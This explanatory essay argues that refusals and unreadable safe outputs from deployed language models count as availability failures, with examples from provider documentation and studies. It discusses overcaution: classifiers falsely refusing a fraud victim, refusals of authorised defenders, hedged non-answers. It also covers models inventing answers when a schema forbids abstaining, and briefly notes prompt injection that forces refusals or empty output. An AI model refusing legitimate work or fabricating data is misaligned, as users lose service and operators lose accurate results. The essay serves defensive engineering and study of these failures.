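# Unusable Safe Behavior as an Availability Risk in Deployed AI Systems

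## Confidentiality, integrity and availability in a language-model deployment

Information security protects information, and the computer systems that hold it, against misuse, error and loss. Practitioners usually divide it into three goals: confidentiality, integrity and availability. All three apply to a service built on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. However, a language model can also decline a request or answer in a form that the surrounding software cannot read. Neither response reveals secrets or directly causes damage, but the customer does not get the answer they needed. Some writers on security count this as a loss of availability. *Artificial Insecurity*, a series from the digital-rights organisation Access Now, calls a model's refusal to discuss a whole topic "arguably an availability issue", because people then cannot use the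 system as intended.

### The three goals

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for federal information security define confidentiality as "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure". A bank breaches it by sending one customer's statement to another customer. Integrity means "guarding against improper information modification or destruction", and it fails when someone alters a $50 transfer so that the ledger shows $500. Availability means "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information". It fails when the bank's website is down and a customer cannot pay her rent on the day it is due, even if her balance is correct and private.

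The last definition covers use as well as access. *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, published by the US standards institute NIST and quoted by Clayton State University, likewise describes a loss of availability as a disruption of access to or use of information. This leaves some room to argue about whether information is available when it arrives on time but in a form nobody can work with. The security writer Donn Parker proposed a separate property, utility, to cover that defect. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST catalogue of attacks, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) take availability for generative AI to be access to a system's "outputs or functionality".

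### How the goals conflict

Most security measures that keep the wrong people out also delay or block some of the right ones. A bank that locks an account after three wrong passwords stops a thief who is guessing, but also a customer who has forgotten her password. Measures that improve availability can likewise weaken confidentiality. A second copy of the records in another city keeps the service running through a power cut, but it also gives a thief a second place to look. Protecting integrity can cause delays too, since a bank that rechecks every transfer by hand will make fewer mistakes but pay people late.

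The conflict is hardest to avoid when a safeguard breaks down or cannot reach a decision, because it must then do something by default. Suppose a shop has an electric lock on its only door, and a fire cuts the power. If the lock fails open, it releases, so the people inside can leave but anyone outside can walk in. If it fails closed, it stays shut, which secures the stock but traps the people. Similarly, when there is an error or a doubt, a software control that fails open lets the request through, and one that fails closed blocks it. Whether failing closed is the prudent choice depends on the circumstances, such as who is inside the shop and what it contains.

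Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service has a content filter that fails open. The filter checks both what goes into a model and what comes out. If it is down or too slow, the request "still completes without content filtering", according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, and the response includes an error message saying so. A company that would rather fail closed can check for that message and withhold the answer, but it has to write the check itself. When the filter is running, it blocks the prohibited content it detects, so how strict a control is in normal operation doesn't determine how it fails.

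### When protective software causes the outage

The best-known recent example of a safeguard taking down the systems it protected comes from computer security rather than language models. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released an update for its Falcon sensor, a program that watches Windows computers for signs of attack. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) of its investigation reports that the sensor expected 20 input fields but the update supplied 21. The sensor therefore tried to read memory outside the permitted area, and Windows crashed. Four earlier updates of the same kind had worked, and a bug in the program CrowdStrike used to check updates before release let the faulty one pass.

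Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number of affected devices at 8.5 million, under one percent of all Windows machines. The small percentage was misleading because many of the machines ran critical services. Insurance Journal (2024) reported grounded flights, broadcasters off the air, and customers without access to healthcare or banking. It took until 29 July for about 99% of CrowdStrike's sensors to come back online.

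No attacker caused the outage, and CrowdStrike and an outside reviewer concluded that no attacker could have exploited the bug. Counting only leaks and tampering would therefore have missed the incident. The parallel with a language model's refusal is imperfect, because the Falcon sensor crashed on data in an unexpected format rather than blocking something it had classified as dangerous. The crash is closer to a case where a model's answer is harmless but has one field too many for the program that reads it.

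### The path of one request

A service built on a language model usually involves two companies. The provider supplies the model and sets its built-in safeguards, while the operator builds the service and is responsible to customers for it. As Vassilev and colleagues observe, this division of labour is more common in generative AI than in older kinds of machine learning, and it means that no single party controls everything that can stop a request.

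An imaginary operator's support desk receives 100,000 emails a day. For each email, the operator's software looks up the sender's confidential account record and passes it to a model with the email. The model must return JSON, a text format of labelled fields that other programs can read. One field names the department that should get the ticket and another holds a draft reply. A schema specifies the required fields and their types in a form that software can check. Real services do similar work. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives the example of a call centre that summarises conversations and redacts customers' personal details from them.

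One email, say a complaint about a double charge, travels as follows.

| Stage | What happens | What can stop the email here | Who controls the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The customer writes and sends the email | Nothing yet | Nobody |
| Operator's software | It identifies the sender, fetches the account record and assembles the prompt | Access rules on the record; limits on size or file type | Operator |
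| Input filter | It inspects the prompt | A block before the model answers | Provider for built-in filters, operator for added ones |
| Model | It writes the JSON | A refusal learned in training | Provider, though the operator's instructions have some influence |
| Output filter | It inspects the model's text | A block, a mask over some words, or a cut partway through | Provider for built-in filters, operator for added ones |
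| Parser | It reads the JSON and compares it with the schema | Rejection of anything that does not match | Operator |
| Action | The ticket joins a queue and the draft reply goes out or waits for review | A permission rule or a human approver | Operator |

Control is most mixed at the two filters. Engineers call any control on what a deployed model accepts or returns a guardrail. Many guardrails rely on a safety classifier, a separate model that inspects text and can stop it. In Amazon's cloud the operator picks the policies, and AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* sets out the sequence. The guardrail compares the input with every chosen policy at once. If the input breaks one, the application receives a preset message and the guardrail discards the model's work. Otherwise the guardrail examines the response, and then passes it on unchanged, masks the sensitive parts or substitutes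 the preset message. AWS also updates the underlying classifiers from time to time, automatically, and advises operators to keep testing. So the support desk could find more of its mail blocked on Tuesday than on Monday without anyone there having touched a setting. (After the 2024 outage, CrowdStrike gave its customers more say over when updates of its own reach them.)

Microsoft divides control differently, letting operators on its Foundry platform choose how strict the harmful-content filters are. For models that Azure sells directly, however, only customers with Microsoft's approval may switch the filters off. Foundry also has two checkpoints in preview for agents, which are models that can call other programs. One inspects what the agent proposes to send to a program, and the other inspects what the program returns. If the support desk let the model look up the account record itself,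 the lookup could trigger a filter at either checkpoint before the model began writing its reply.

Operators may not notice every stop, because stops take different forms. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, written for developers who use Claude models, lists three. Input that fails validation produces an error code. When a classifier intervenes, the response carries the label "refusal" as its reason for stopping. When the model itself declines, the refusal arrives as ordinary text without that label. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a classifier's refusal returns status 200, the web's code for success, and may have no content, so monitoring that counts only errors will miss it. On Azure, a blocked prompt returns status 400, an error. An operator that moved its support desk from Azure to Anthropic's platform and kept the same dashboard could find that blocked prompts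 no longer appeared in its error count, even though customers were still waiting for answers.

### A leak, a corrupted result and an unusable safe response

Each of the three goals can fail at the support desk, and the failures look quite different from the operator's chair.

An operator can disclose confidential information while every measure of speed and reliability looks healthy. For example, if two customers share a name, the lookup might fetch the wrong record and the draft reply might quote a stranger's home address. The JSON still matches the schema, and the email goes out within seconds. A hostile sender might get the same result by hiding instructions in an email, since a language model receives instructions and data through one channel. Vassilev and colleagues argue that this weakness underlies many attacks on language-model applications.

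The double-charge example can also illustrate a corrupted result. The account record shows two payments of $40. The model returns valid JSON that sends the ticket to the right department, but the draft reply promises a refund of $400. Nobody has seen anything they shouldn't, and the answer came promptly, but the refund amount is wrong. The parser cannot detect the error because $400 is a valid number.

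Suppose an operator uses a language model to route support emails, and a customer writes that someone has broken into her account. She pastes in the suspicious message that tricked her and asks how the thief got in. A classifier mistakes her email for a request for help with hacking, and the provider returns a success code with an empty answer. The parser finds no JSON and no department, so unless the operator planned for this, the ticket never reaches a department. If the model had declined in its own words, the parser would have rejected that response too. The customer's record stays private and she receives no false statement, but she gets no reply while a thief is in her account. Operators can call this breakage, meaning legitimate work that fails because a response was a refusal or was unusable, and consider it alongside leakage, the disclosure of protected information to someone not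 entitled to it.

### False positives and false negatives

The classifier in the last example made a false positive, meaning that it flagged something harmless. A false negative is the opposite mistake, when a filter passes something it should have stopped. ("Positive" is used here as in medicine, where a positive test is one that detected its target.) These errors can be hard to predict from the text. A post on a Microsoft forum, *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, describes a French-language chatbot instructed to ask new users whether they preferred the formal or the informal word for "you". The filter blocked the instruction as sexual content of medium severity. One developer's complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that a filter can block text that a reasonable person wouldn't have thought to test.

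Providers do measure the false-positive rate, and Anthropic uses it in pricing. As of September 2026, when a Claude classifier refuses a request before the model has written anything, Anthropic charges for the refusal only in categories where it finds few false positives. It charges for refusals over biological harm but not for those over cyber harm, which suggests that it is less confident in the cyber refusals. The customer with the stolen account would be in the cyber category.

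A classifier typically gives each text a score, and the filter blocks any text that scores above a threshold someone has set. For a given classifier, lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more innocent texts. A better classifier can both miss fewer attacks and block fewer innocent texts, but someone still has to choose the threshold.

The balance also depends heavily on how rare attacks are. Suppose that 100 of the support desk's 100,000 daily emails are hostile, and that its filter catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. The filter stops 95 attacks and misses 5. It also blocks 999 legitimate emails, so about 91% of the emails it blocks are legitimate, even though its error rate on legitimate mail is only 1%. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much a lost email and a leaked record each harm the operator.

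False negatives correspond only loosely to leaks, and false positives to lost availability. The output filter may still stop a hostile email that gets past the input filter, or the record may contain nothing worth stealing. The support desk can also lose a ticket without any filter making a mistake, if the model writes a sensible reply but leaves out a comma that the parser needs.

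## Whether a safe but unusable answer is an availability failure

The customer with the stolen account received no reply, and nobody learned anything they shouldn't have. Her email met an unusable safe response, meaning one that causes no safety violation but that a legitimate user or program cannot use. An operator might record this as a security loss, as a shortcoming of the product, or as a safeguard doing its job. The argument for recording it as a loss of availability has three premises:

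- P1: Availability means that authorised users can get a service and use it.
- P2: A response that they cannot use gives them no use of the service.
- P3: Whether the cause is an attack, a fault or caution does not change what they lost.
- Conclusion: When an authorised user receives an unusable safe response, the service has lost availability.

This conclusion doesn't settle whether the loss was worth accepting. A bank's password lockout also keeps customers who forget their passwords out of their accounts, and the bank may be right to use it.

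### Testing the premises

P1 relies on the statutory definition of availability, which covers the use of information as well as access to it. The U.S. Code's definition of a security incident is worded more widely and covers jeopardy to the availability of "information or an information system". The support desk is an information system, and the customer could not use it. This remains true even though a literal reader could object that a refused answer is information that never existed and that the customer's account record stayed as accessible as before.

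However, P1 is plausible only if "use" means the uses that the operator has undertaken to support, such as reading a complaint and sending it to the right department, rather than every use that anyone might want. A library that lacks a particular book is still available. Several of the disputes about refusals depend on this qualification.

P2 is too strong because a response can be partly useful, and its usefulness depends on who receives it. A clerk can read a draft reply that is missing its closing bracket, but a parser rejects it. *A New Framework for Information Security to Avoid Information Anarchy* (Parker, 1995) grades losses of availability from total destruction with no recovery to inconvenient access with full and timely recovery. Grading P2 the same way makes the conclusion a matter of degree too, which fits real services better than a yes or no.

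P3 is the most contested premise. Parker counted accidental and intentional losses alike, and the statutory definition of availability mentions no cause. Most people would also call the CrowdStrike outage a loss of availability, although it wasn't an attack. But the same statute describes information security as protection from "unauthorized" access, disruption and so on. Someone who considers that word important could agree that the customer lost availability and still deny that the security team is responsible for addressing her loss.

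Caution also differs from a fault because it can prevent harm. The Falcon sensor's crash made nobody safer, whereas the support desk's filter stops 95 attacks a day. P3 still holds, since it concerns only what the users lost, and the customer waits just as long whether or not the filter stopped an attack elsewhere. The 95 attacks matter when the operator decides whether that loss was worth it.

The cause of a failure also matters for diagnosis. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target* (2026), a study of 400 trials in which language models attacked a test system, warns against mistaking a provider's overloaded servers for refusals. The two are "mechanically and statistically distinct", and confusing them makes a model's safety behaviour look erratic when only its capacity varied. They also need different fixes, since retrying later may clear an overload but will often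 produce the same refusal. An operator can still count both in one availability figure if it also records the cause of each failure. This follows the rule of separating what is broken from why, given in *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services.

### Objections to the argument

Many people use "availability" to mean uptime, the share of the day for which a system is running. By that measure, the support desk was available all day. Engineers who run large services often measure the proportion of requests that succeed instead. Google's *Embracing Risk* calculates availability this way, so a service with a target of 99.99% and 2.5 million requests a day can fail 250 of them and still meet the target. The support desk's filter blocks 999 of 99,900 legitimate emails, so its availability is at most 99%. A 99.99% target would have allowed about 10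 failures. But the success rate counts all failures equally, even though some requests matter more than others. Google's example is that failing a new user's sign-up is different from failing a background check for new email. Likewise, losing an email about a thief in an account is worse than losing one about opening hours.

The stolen-account email met a false refusal, meaning that the service refused a request it should have answered. The provider built its classifier to stop people who want help breaking into accounts, but it stopped a victim. The provider would also count this as an error, so the case does not fit the objection that a refusal is the service working as designed.

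The complaint is stronger when the company intends the refusal. Access Now describes Google's chatbot Bard allegedly answering any question that mentioned words such as "Gaza" with a stock phrase about lacking the capacity to help. If Google intended this, Bard worked as designed, but people researching the region still got nothing from it. Whether this was a loss of availability depends on what Google had offered them. Google's monitoring guidance includes failures of this kind, which it calls errors by policy. For example, if a team has committed to answering within one second, any slower answer counts as an error, even if the software ran correctly. By the same reasoning, a support desk that never offered tax advice does not have an availability failure when it declines to give any.

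A harder objection is that the provider's policy, rather than the operator, may determine what is authorised, because operators don't fully control what their services will answer. "Authorised" can mean that the operator allows someone to see an account record, or that the provider allows its model to produce a certain kind of content. A customer can be entitled to see her own record and still ask for something that the provider withholds.

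According to *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026), providers usually write a detailed policy and then train the model on examples derived from it. But the same request to scan a private codebase for common vulnerabilities could come from someone maintaining the code or someone preparing a break-in. The framework therefore rates requests by their content, including how much they would contribute to an attack and how often legitimate users make them. A provider using this approach judges classes of request, while the operator may know a good deal about the individual user. Passing that knowledge to the model does not necessarily help. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from an official cyber-defence competition and found that refusals were more frequent when prompts signalled that the defenders had authorisation.

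The objection is right about who causes the refusal, but it doesn't show that the customer lost nothing. If the provider's policy permits her request and the classifier blocks it anyway, both companies should call that a false refusal. If the policy forbids the request, the provider has kept to its terms, and the operator has promised something the provider does not sell. In both cases, the customer doesn't get what she asked for. *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) states the general point for engineers: "You're only as available as the sum of your dependencies". If a provider refuses 1% of legitimate mail, the operator cannot serve more than 99% of it unless it has another way to handle the refused messages.

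If the operator alone decided which requests were authorised, a company that sold phishing emails could log every refusal as an outage. So a refusal should count as an availability failure only if the request was also legitimate, and someone who doesn't profit from serving the request should be able to judge that.

The phishing company is an extreme case of a more general worry, that a wish for fewer safeguards could pass as a security need. *Defensive Refusal Bias* calls the refusal of legitimate defenders "safety-induced denial-of-service". Denial of service usually means an attack that floods a service with traffic so that nobody else can reach it, so the phrase makes a safeguard sound like an attack. A firm that finds refusals annoying could use the phrase to press for weaker filters.

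Yet recording a loss does not commit anyone to removing the control that caused it. Parker listed "minimization of adverse effects of security on information use" among the ordinary controls an organisation needs, in the same talk that recommended cryptography and access restrictions. Access Now criticises refusals but grants that there are legitimate safety reasons for declining some requests about self-harm or illegal activities. Switching off the support desk's filter would restore the blocked emails but let in the attacks, and nobody can judge that trade by availability alone. The abuse is still possible if an operator reports only the blocked work. To guard against it, the operator can report leakage next to breakage and have reviewers check a sample of refused requests, so that refusals of attackers don't inflate the breakage figure.

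### Where other classifications put the failure

Parker thought that three goals left out real losses, so he added authenticity, utility and possession. He defended each of his six elements with a scenario that, he argued, no other element covered. His scenario for availability is a saboteur who removes a file's name from a computer's directories, so that users can no longer reach the file although it is intact. His scenario for utility is an organisation that encrypts its only copy of valuable information and then accidentally erases the key. The information is then "available but in a form that is not useful", and its confidentiality has, if anything, improved. This closely resembles an unusable safe response, where a protective step also goes wrong and leaves users with something they cannot use, without revealing any secret.

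Parker's scheme would therefore put most of these responses under utility, but the boundary between utility and availability is hard to maintain. A model that answers in prose when the program needs JSON has a utility problem, while an empty response looks more like the missing file. His appendix also uses a dictionary definition of availability, "capable of use for the accomplishment of a purpose", which the encrypted file would fail as well. Parker pairs the two elements and gives them common controls, including easily accessible backup copies. For an operator, utility probably works best as a subheading of availability, covering cases where something arrived in the wrong form. These usually need a developer rather than more server capacity.

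Reliability engineers would call the same event a failed request. Google distinguishes requests that fail explicitly, with an error code, from those that fail implicitly, with a success code and the wrong content. A classifier's refusal that returns a success code and no text is an implicit failure, the kind that only a test of the whole path from request to result can detect. Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a chapter on setting reliability targets, recommends measuring reliability as the number of good events divided by the total. It also says that any target below 100% needs an owner who can trade reliability against new features, normally the product owner. At the support desk, that person would also need a say in how strict the filters are.

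In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues define an "availability breakdown" in generative AI as an attack intended to disrupt other people's timely and consistent access to a system. The taxonomy excludes failures without an adversary, so it doesn't cover accidental overcaution. However, the effects it describes resemble those of accidental failures. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page can make a model give unhelpful output, stop using a search tool, swap letters for lookalikes that break later programs, or emit a special marker that leaves the output empty. A parser could not distinguish that empty output from one caused by a mistaken classifier. Limiting the taxonomy to attacks is reasonable and doesn't imply that accidents are harmless. It would mislead only an operator that took it for a complete list of the ways to lose availability.

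Most published work that applies the three goals (often abbreviated CIA) to language models has the same restriction. Rehberger (2024), in *Trust No AI*, sorts real exploits under the three headings, but covers only prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model reads. *A CIA Triad-Based Taxonomy of Prompt Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) defines attacks on availability broadly, including damage to a model's "usability or responsiveness" and to its ability to give coherent and meaningful output. Its remedies are mostly about load, such as limiting how many requests one user can send, capping the size of inputs and spreading work across servers. None of them would have helped the customer with the stolen account. The taxonomy also discusses attacks that make a model get its mathematics wrong under availability, though a wrong sum fits more naturally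 under integrity. If any output that disappoints the user counts as an availability failure, the three goals are no longer separate.

Other writers count losses of availability that no attacker caused. In *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) treat failures that reduce usefulness without producing harmful content as a concern of language-model security, and they note that protective mechanisms can lower performance. Access Now takes the broadest view. It counts OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o, a model to which some users had become emotionally attached, as a disruption of availability because the replacements lacked the connection those users expected. This goes beyond what P1 supports, unless OpenAI had committed to keep providing that connection.

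The choice between classifications has practical effects. Suppose that the provider updates its classifier overnight, and the share of legitimate mail that the support desk's filter blocks rises from 1% to 3%, or about 3,000 emails a day. An operator would probably respond along these lines:

| How the operator classifies the loss | Who owns it | What staff measure | Whether the rise is an incident |
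|---|---|---|---|
| Availability, whatever the cause | Security and service teams together | Share of legitimate requests that got a usable answer | Yes, above a limit the operator sets |
| Parker's utility | Developers responsible for the form of the output | Share of outputs fit for their purpose | Yes, since accidents count |
| A failed request | Product owner | Good responses divided by all requests | Yes, if the service misses its target |
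| Availability breakdown, as Vassilev and colleagues define it | Team that deals with attacks | Attacks that disrupted the service | No, unless someone finds an attacker |

Under the U.S. Code, an event that jeopardises availability at a federal agency is an incident only if it does so "without lawful authority", or if it violates a law or a policy on security or acceptable use. A provider that tightens a filter under its contract arguably has that authority. An agency could then lose the use of a system for 3,000 emails a day without any legal incident. If the agency wanted such a loss to trigger an investigation, it could set a limit on these losses in its own security policy, so that exceeding the limit would arguably be a violation.

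For everyday work, "failed request" is the most practical of these labels because staff can count failures before they agree on the cause. Calling the failures a loss of availability helps when the operator reviews its safeguards, because the people who decide how strict the filters should be then see the blocked mail in the same report as the leaks.

### Hard cases

Under the definition, with the qualifications to P1 and P2, a service loses availability to the extent that authorised users make legitimate requests of a kind it has committed to handle and do not get timely answers that they or their programs can use.

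Refusing an attacker is not a loss of availability under this definition. If a thief asks for another customer's address and the filter blocks him, the address stays confidential and no authorised user is denied service. Vassilev and colleagues have a separate category, misuse enablement, for attacks that get round a system's restrictions, so in their scheme an attack succeeds when the system fails to refuse. The distinction is hard to apply in practice because a thief and a customer can send the same words, and the operator may learn which of them it refused only after an investigation, if at all.

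Returning prose when the program needs JSON is a loss of availability, even if every sentence is correct. Parker would call it a loss of utility. The severity depends on whether anyone sees the rejected text. If a clerk sees it and routes the ticket by hand, the customer suffers a delay, but if nobody looks, she gets nothing. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) observes that a response with sound reasoning and the wrong format causes no visible trouble until another program tries to use it.

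Valid JSON with empty fields can be a failure of either availability or integrity, depending on how the software reads the blanks. Suppose one field should list signs of fraud on the account, and the model leaves it empty because it has declined to discuss hacking. If the software treats the blank as a missing answer and passes the ticket to a person, the operator has lost some availability. If it takes the blank to mean no signs of fraud, the record now contains a false statement, which is a loss of integrity and probably the worse of the two. Vinay describes a wider class of outputs that are valid in form but wrong for the application, and warns that they fail silently. In a similar scenario from Parker, a software company delivered a payments program without its check for duplicate bills, and an accountant used the gap to embezzle. Parker classed the fault as one of integrity because the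 program was incomplete, although it ran and was useful within its limits.

An answer can also be so hedged that nobody can act on it. The customer asks whether to freeze her card, and the reply lists some considerations and suggests that she consult a professional. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in conversations about mental health, would count this as a refusal if it does not engage with her request as the context requires, even though the model never says no. The hedged reply is a loss of availability if the account record supports a clear answer and the desk exists to give one. If the record leaves the matter open, the hedged reply is accurate and is not a failure, and a confident reply would risk a loss of integrity. A fair test is whether a competent clerk with the same record could have told her what to do.

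A late answer is the easiest of these cases to classify, because the statutory definition includes timeliness and Parker's list of threats to availability includes delay. How late is too late depends on the request and on what the operator promised. A two-day delay makes correct advice about a thief who has broken into an account nearly worthless, but hardly matters to someone asking about next month's opening hours.

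Suppose instead that the operator switches to a weaker model without telling anyone. Availability holds if the answers are still usable, and falls if more of them are incomplete or unreadable. If more of them are wrong, integrity falls. Vinay warns that falling back to weaker models can reduce correctness without triggering any alert, so users often notice the problem before monitoring detects it. Hiding the switch is a separate problem. Parker's example of a failure of authenticity is a distributor who sold an obscure publisher's book under a famous publisher's name. An operator that presents the weaker model's answers as the stronger model's does something similar. The U.S. Code includes authenticity within integrity, so this misrepresentation is an integrity failure even if every answer is right.

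Finally, a refusal may tell the user where to get help. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that users generally prefer refusals that give an explanation and an alternative. But users can prefer such a refusal and still not get help, so the classification depends on whether the alternative does what the user came for. If the support desk refuses the stolen-account email but gives the number of a fraud line that can lock the account at once, the customer loses a few minutes, but if the number leads to a recorded message, she loses about as much as she would from an empty reply.

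The distinction matters more when someone mentions suicide. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) points out that people who mention it are typically expressing distress rather than asking for help to harm themselves, and it distinguishes refusing harmful assistance from refusing to engage with a person who wants support. If a user asks for a method and the model declines and gives a crisis line number, no legitimate request has gone unanswered. But if a user comes to a support service to talk, and it gives him the same number and ends the conversation, he has lost the use of the service, even though the response may be worded identically.

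## Safe answers that software cannot read

A person who receives a refusal can rephrase the question or call someone, but a program can only do what its developers planned for, and many developers plan only for answers. Suppose the model at the support desk declines the stolen-account email in a polite sentence. The status code indicates success, so the program passes the sentence to the parser, which raises an error because the text starts with "I" instead of an opening brace. The program never reaches the line that queues the ticket. If no code catches the error, the program may crash and lose the other emails it was handling.

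### Five forms of the failure

In the simplest case, a model refuses in prose when the program needs JSON. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) asked thirteen models questions that their input did not contain the answer to, such as how the public had reacted to a post that showed 870 replies but none of their text. When the required JSON form did not allow "unknown" as an answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a prose explanation in all 40 trials, and Claude Opus 4.8 broke the format in 39 of 53. Usman calls the downside of such honest replies a "refusal tax" and describes the replies as "operationally indistinguishable from an outage". The models were declining to make something up rather than refusing a dangerous request, but a parser fails in the same way on both.

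A provider can put the refusal in a separate field. This helps programs that check it, but a program that reads only the usual field gets an empty list or a missing value. Asking for the first item of an empty list normally raises an error, whereas a missing value can pass unnoticed from one function to the next until a ticket enters the system with no department. The error is probably better, because somebody will notice it.

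In the third form, a filter stops a response partway. Many services stream their output, sending it in pieces as the model writes. The support desk might receive a department and half a draft reply, with no closing brace. A strict parser rejects the fragment, but some programs act on the output before it is complete. OpenAI's guide to Structured Outputs, its feature for making replies fit a schema, suggests streaming for showing fields one by one or using them as soon as they arrive. Anthropic tells developers to discard any partial output after a refusal, but the program may have already sent part of the reply to the customer.

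A response can also fit the schema but carry no content, for example with empty strings for both the department and the draft. If the schema requires only that both fields be strings, the parser accepts the response. No error appears, and the ticket waits in a queue that nobody reads.

The last form affects later requests. A chat program usually sends the earlier conversation along with each new message, so a message that triggered a refusal is sent again each time. Anthropic warns that continuing without a reset "will result in continued refusals". The customer with the stolen account could drop that question, ask about opening hours, and be refused again. Staff who looked only at the latest message would find nothing wrong with it. The program has to remove or rephrase the message that caused the first refusal, or clear the conversation. For the same reason, planted text that forces a refusal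 can block more than one reply.

### How the providers report a refusal

The two companies' documentation describes these signals:

| Event | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal before any output | Status 200, stop reason "refusal", empty content, and a policy category where one applies | An explanation in a separate "refusal" field, or a content item of type "refusal" |
| A filter stops the output partway | The same stop reason, after some text | Finish reason "content_filter", possibly with partial JSON |
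| The model declines in its own words | Ordinary text with no label | The same separate field or item, when the developer uses Structured Outputs |

Anthropic's refusal categories include cyber harm, biological harm and a general one for other parts of its usage policy, though some refusals have no category. The response also includes an explanatory sentence, but the company may change the wording, so a program should show the sentence to people and base its decisions on the category.

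One category of refusal can affect developers with harmless aims. Anthropic's classifiers may refuse a request for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning, and the company lists a "reasoning" field in JSON output as a common cause. If the support desk added such a field to help staff check the model's decisions, it could start getting refusals on emails about opening hours. Anthropic suggests asking instead for a short explanation of the answer or for the evidence behind it.

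OpenAI keeps refusals separate from the schema because a refusal "does not necessarily follow the schema" that the developer supplied. The developer's code should check for a refusal before it reads the parsed object. According to OpenAI's guide, the code should also handle responses that reach their length limit or that a content filter interrupts.

Uptime monitoring misses both companies' refusals because they arrive in normal, successful responses. A refusal that comes before any output may even improve the average response time. Refusals are also easy to miss in other parts of Anthropic's platform. When an operator submits requests as a batch, Anthropic lists a refused item as "succeeded". In its service for agents, a refused turn can carry the innocuous stop reason "end_turn", with the refusal recorded elsewhere. The support desk would do better to count the emails that end up as tickets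 in a real department's queue, since all five forms lower that number.

Researchers have run into the same problem when using a language model to judge other models' answers. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a study of a Brazilian-Portuguese model, the judge was Claude, and it refused to score two of the six safety questions whatever the tested model had answered. The scoring program averaged the other four, and the original report did not indicate that any scores were missing. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) handled refusals better. Its judge refused to score 34 of 800 items (4.25%), and an author who is a native speaker labelled those by hand.

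Error counts can also mislead in the other direction. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models through a shared gateway. In 2% of cases, the response was an error showing that a safety filter had blocked the request. An operator that treated every error as a server fault would have misclassified these appropriate refusals.

### A handler that catches all five

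The following pseudocode waits for the whole response before it acts on any of it.

```
handle(email, history):
    response = ask_model(history + [email])

    if the call failed or timed out:
        return hand_over(email, "outage")

    if the response carries a refusal label or a refusal field:
        return hand_over(email, "refusal")

    if a filter or a length limit cut the response short:
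        return hand_over(email, "cut off")

    data = parse_json(remove_code_fence(response.text))
    if parsing failed or data does not match the schema:
        return hand_over(email, "unreadable")

    if data.department is not a real department or data.reply is blank:
        return hand_over(email, "empty")

    save(history + [email, response])
    return data

hand_over(email, cause):
    add one to today's count for that cause
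    put the email in a queue for a person
```

The program checks for a refusal before it uses the text, so it never treats a partial answer as complete. It saves the conversation only after it receives a usable answer, which keeps a refused message out of later requests. Every path either creates a ticket or hands the request to a person, and the program counts each failure by cause.

On Azure, a blocked prompt comes back as an error, so the "outage" test would also have to check the error message. When Claude declines in its own words, the handler files the reply under "unreadable", together with ordinary formatting mistakes. Someone has to read a sample of those replies to estimate how many were refusals.

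### Constrained decoding

Developers can prevent most unreadable replies with constrained decoding, which stops the model from writing text that would break the schema. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one of the likely candidates. In constrained decoding, the software converts the schema into rules for which tokens may come next at each point, and removes the candidates that break those rules before it picks. For example, once the model has written the label for the department field and an opening quotation mark, the rules might allow only "billing", "security" and the other real departments, so an apology cannot appear there no matter how high the model scores it.

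OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer a mode that constrains a model's output to a schema, according to *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of how well models extract data from documents. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* advertises the mode as "Always valid: No more JSON.parse() errors". This applies only to text the model writes under the constraint. A classifier's refusal with empty content contains no JSON, so a program that tries to parse it will still fail. *ExtractBench* also found that each provider supports only some schema features, and that none of the output was valid, with or without the mode, on company filings with a 369-field schema.

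When constrained decoding works, it eliminates some failures. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) ran five small models on 14 tasks, without a constraint and with each of two constraint programs. Every output matched the schema with either program, compared with 78.6% to 100% of each model's outputs without one. Accuracy also rose. On a receipt task, two models scored 0 without a constraint because they wrote prices as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required numbers. With the constraint, they wrote the correct numbers and scored 1.

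Other mistakes remained even when the output was valid. One task required a web search and then an email. The smallest model requested only the search. Because the schema allowed a single action, the model scored 0.2 both with and without the constraint. A slightly larger model requested both actions and got full marks, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Chavan's scoring, like most parsers, checked only that the body was present.

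The effect on refusals is more troubling, because a model that cannot decline in prose may invent an answer. Usman repeated the question about the unseen replies under constrained decoding with five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They made up an answer in 98% to 100% of trials. Usman then added "insufficient evidence" to the permitted values and let the other fields stay empty. In 40 trials each, none of the five models abstained on any of the three fields that described the public's reaction.

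Commercial models can behave like this even when the schema is only an instruction in the prompt. When asked in prose, GPT-5.5 invented a public reaction in 2% of trials. It did so every time when a form was required, but never when the form allowed "insufficient evidence". Usman also tried support tickets for untranscribed phone calls. GPT-5.5 filled in the customer's mood in all 20, choosing from a fixed list that had no option for missing information, although it wrote in the free-text quotation field that no quote was available.

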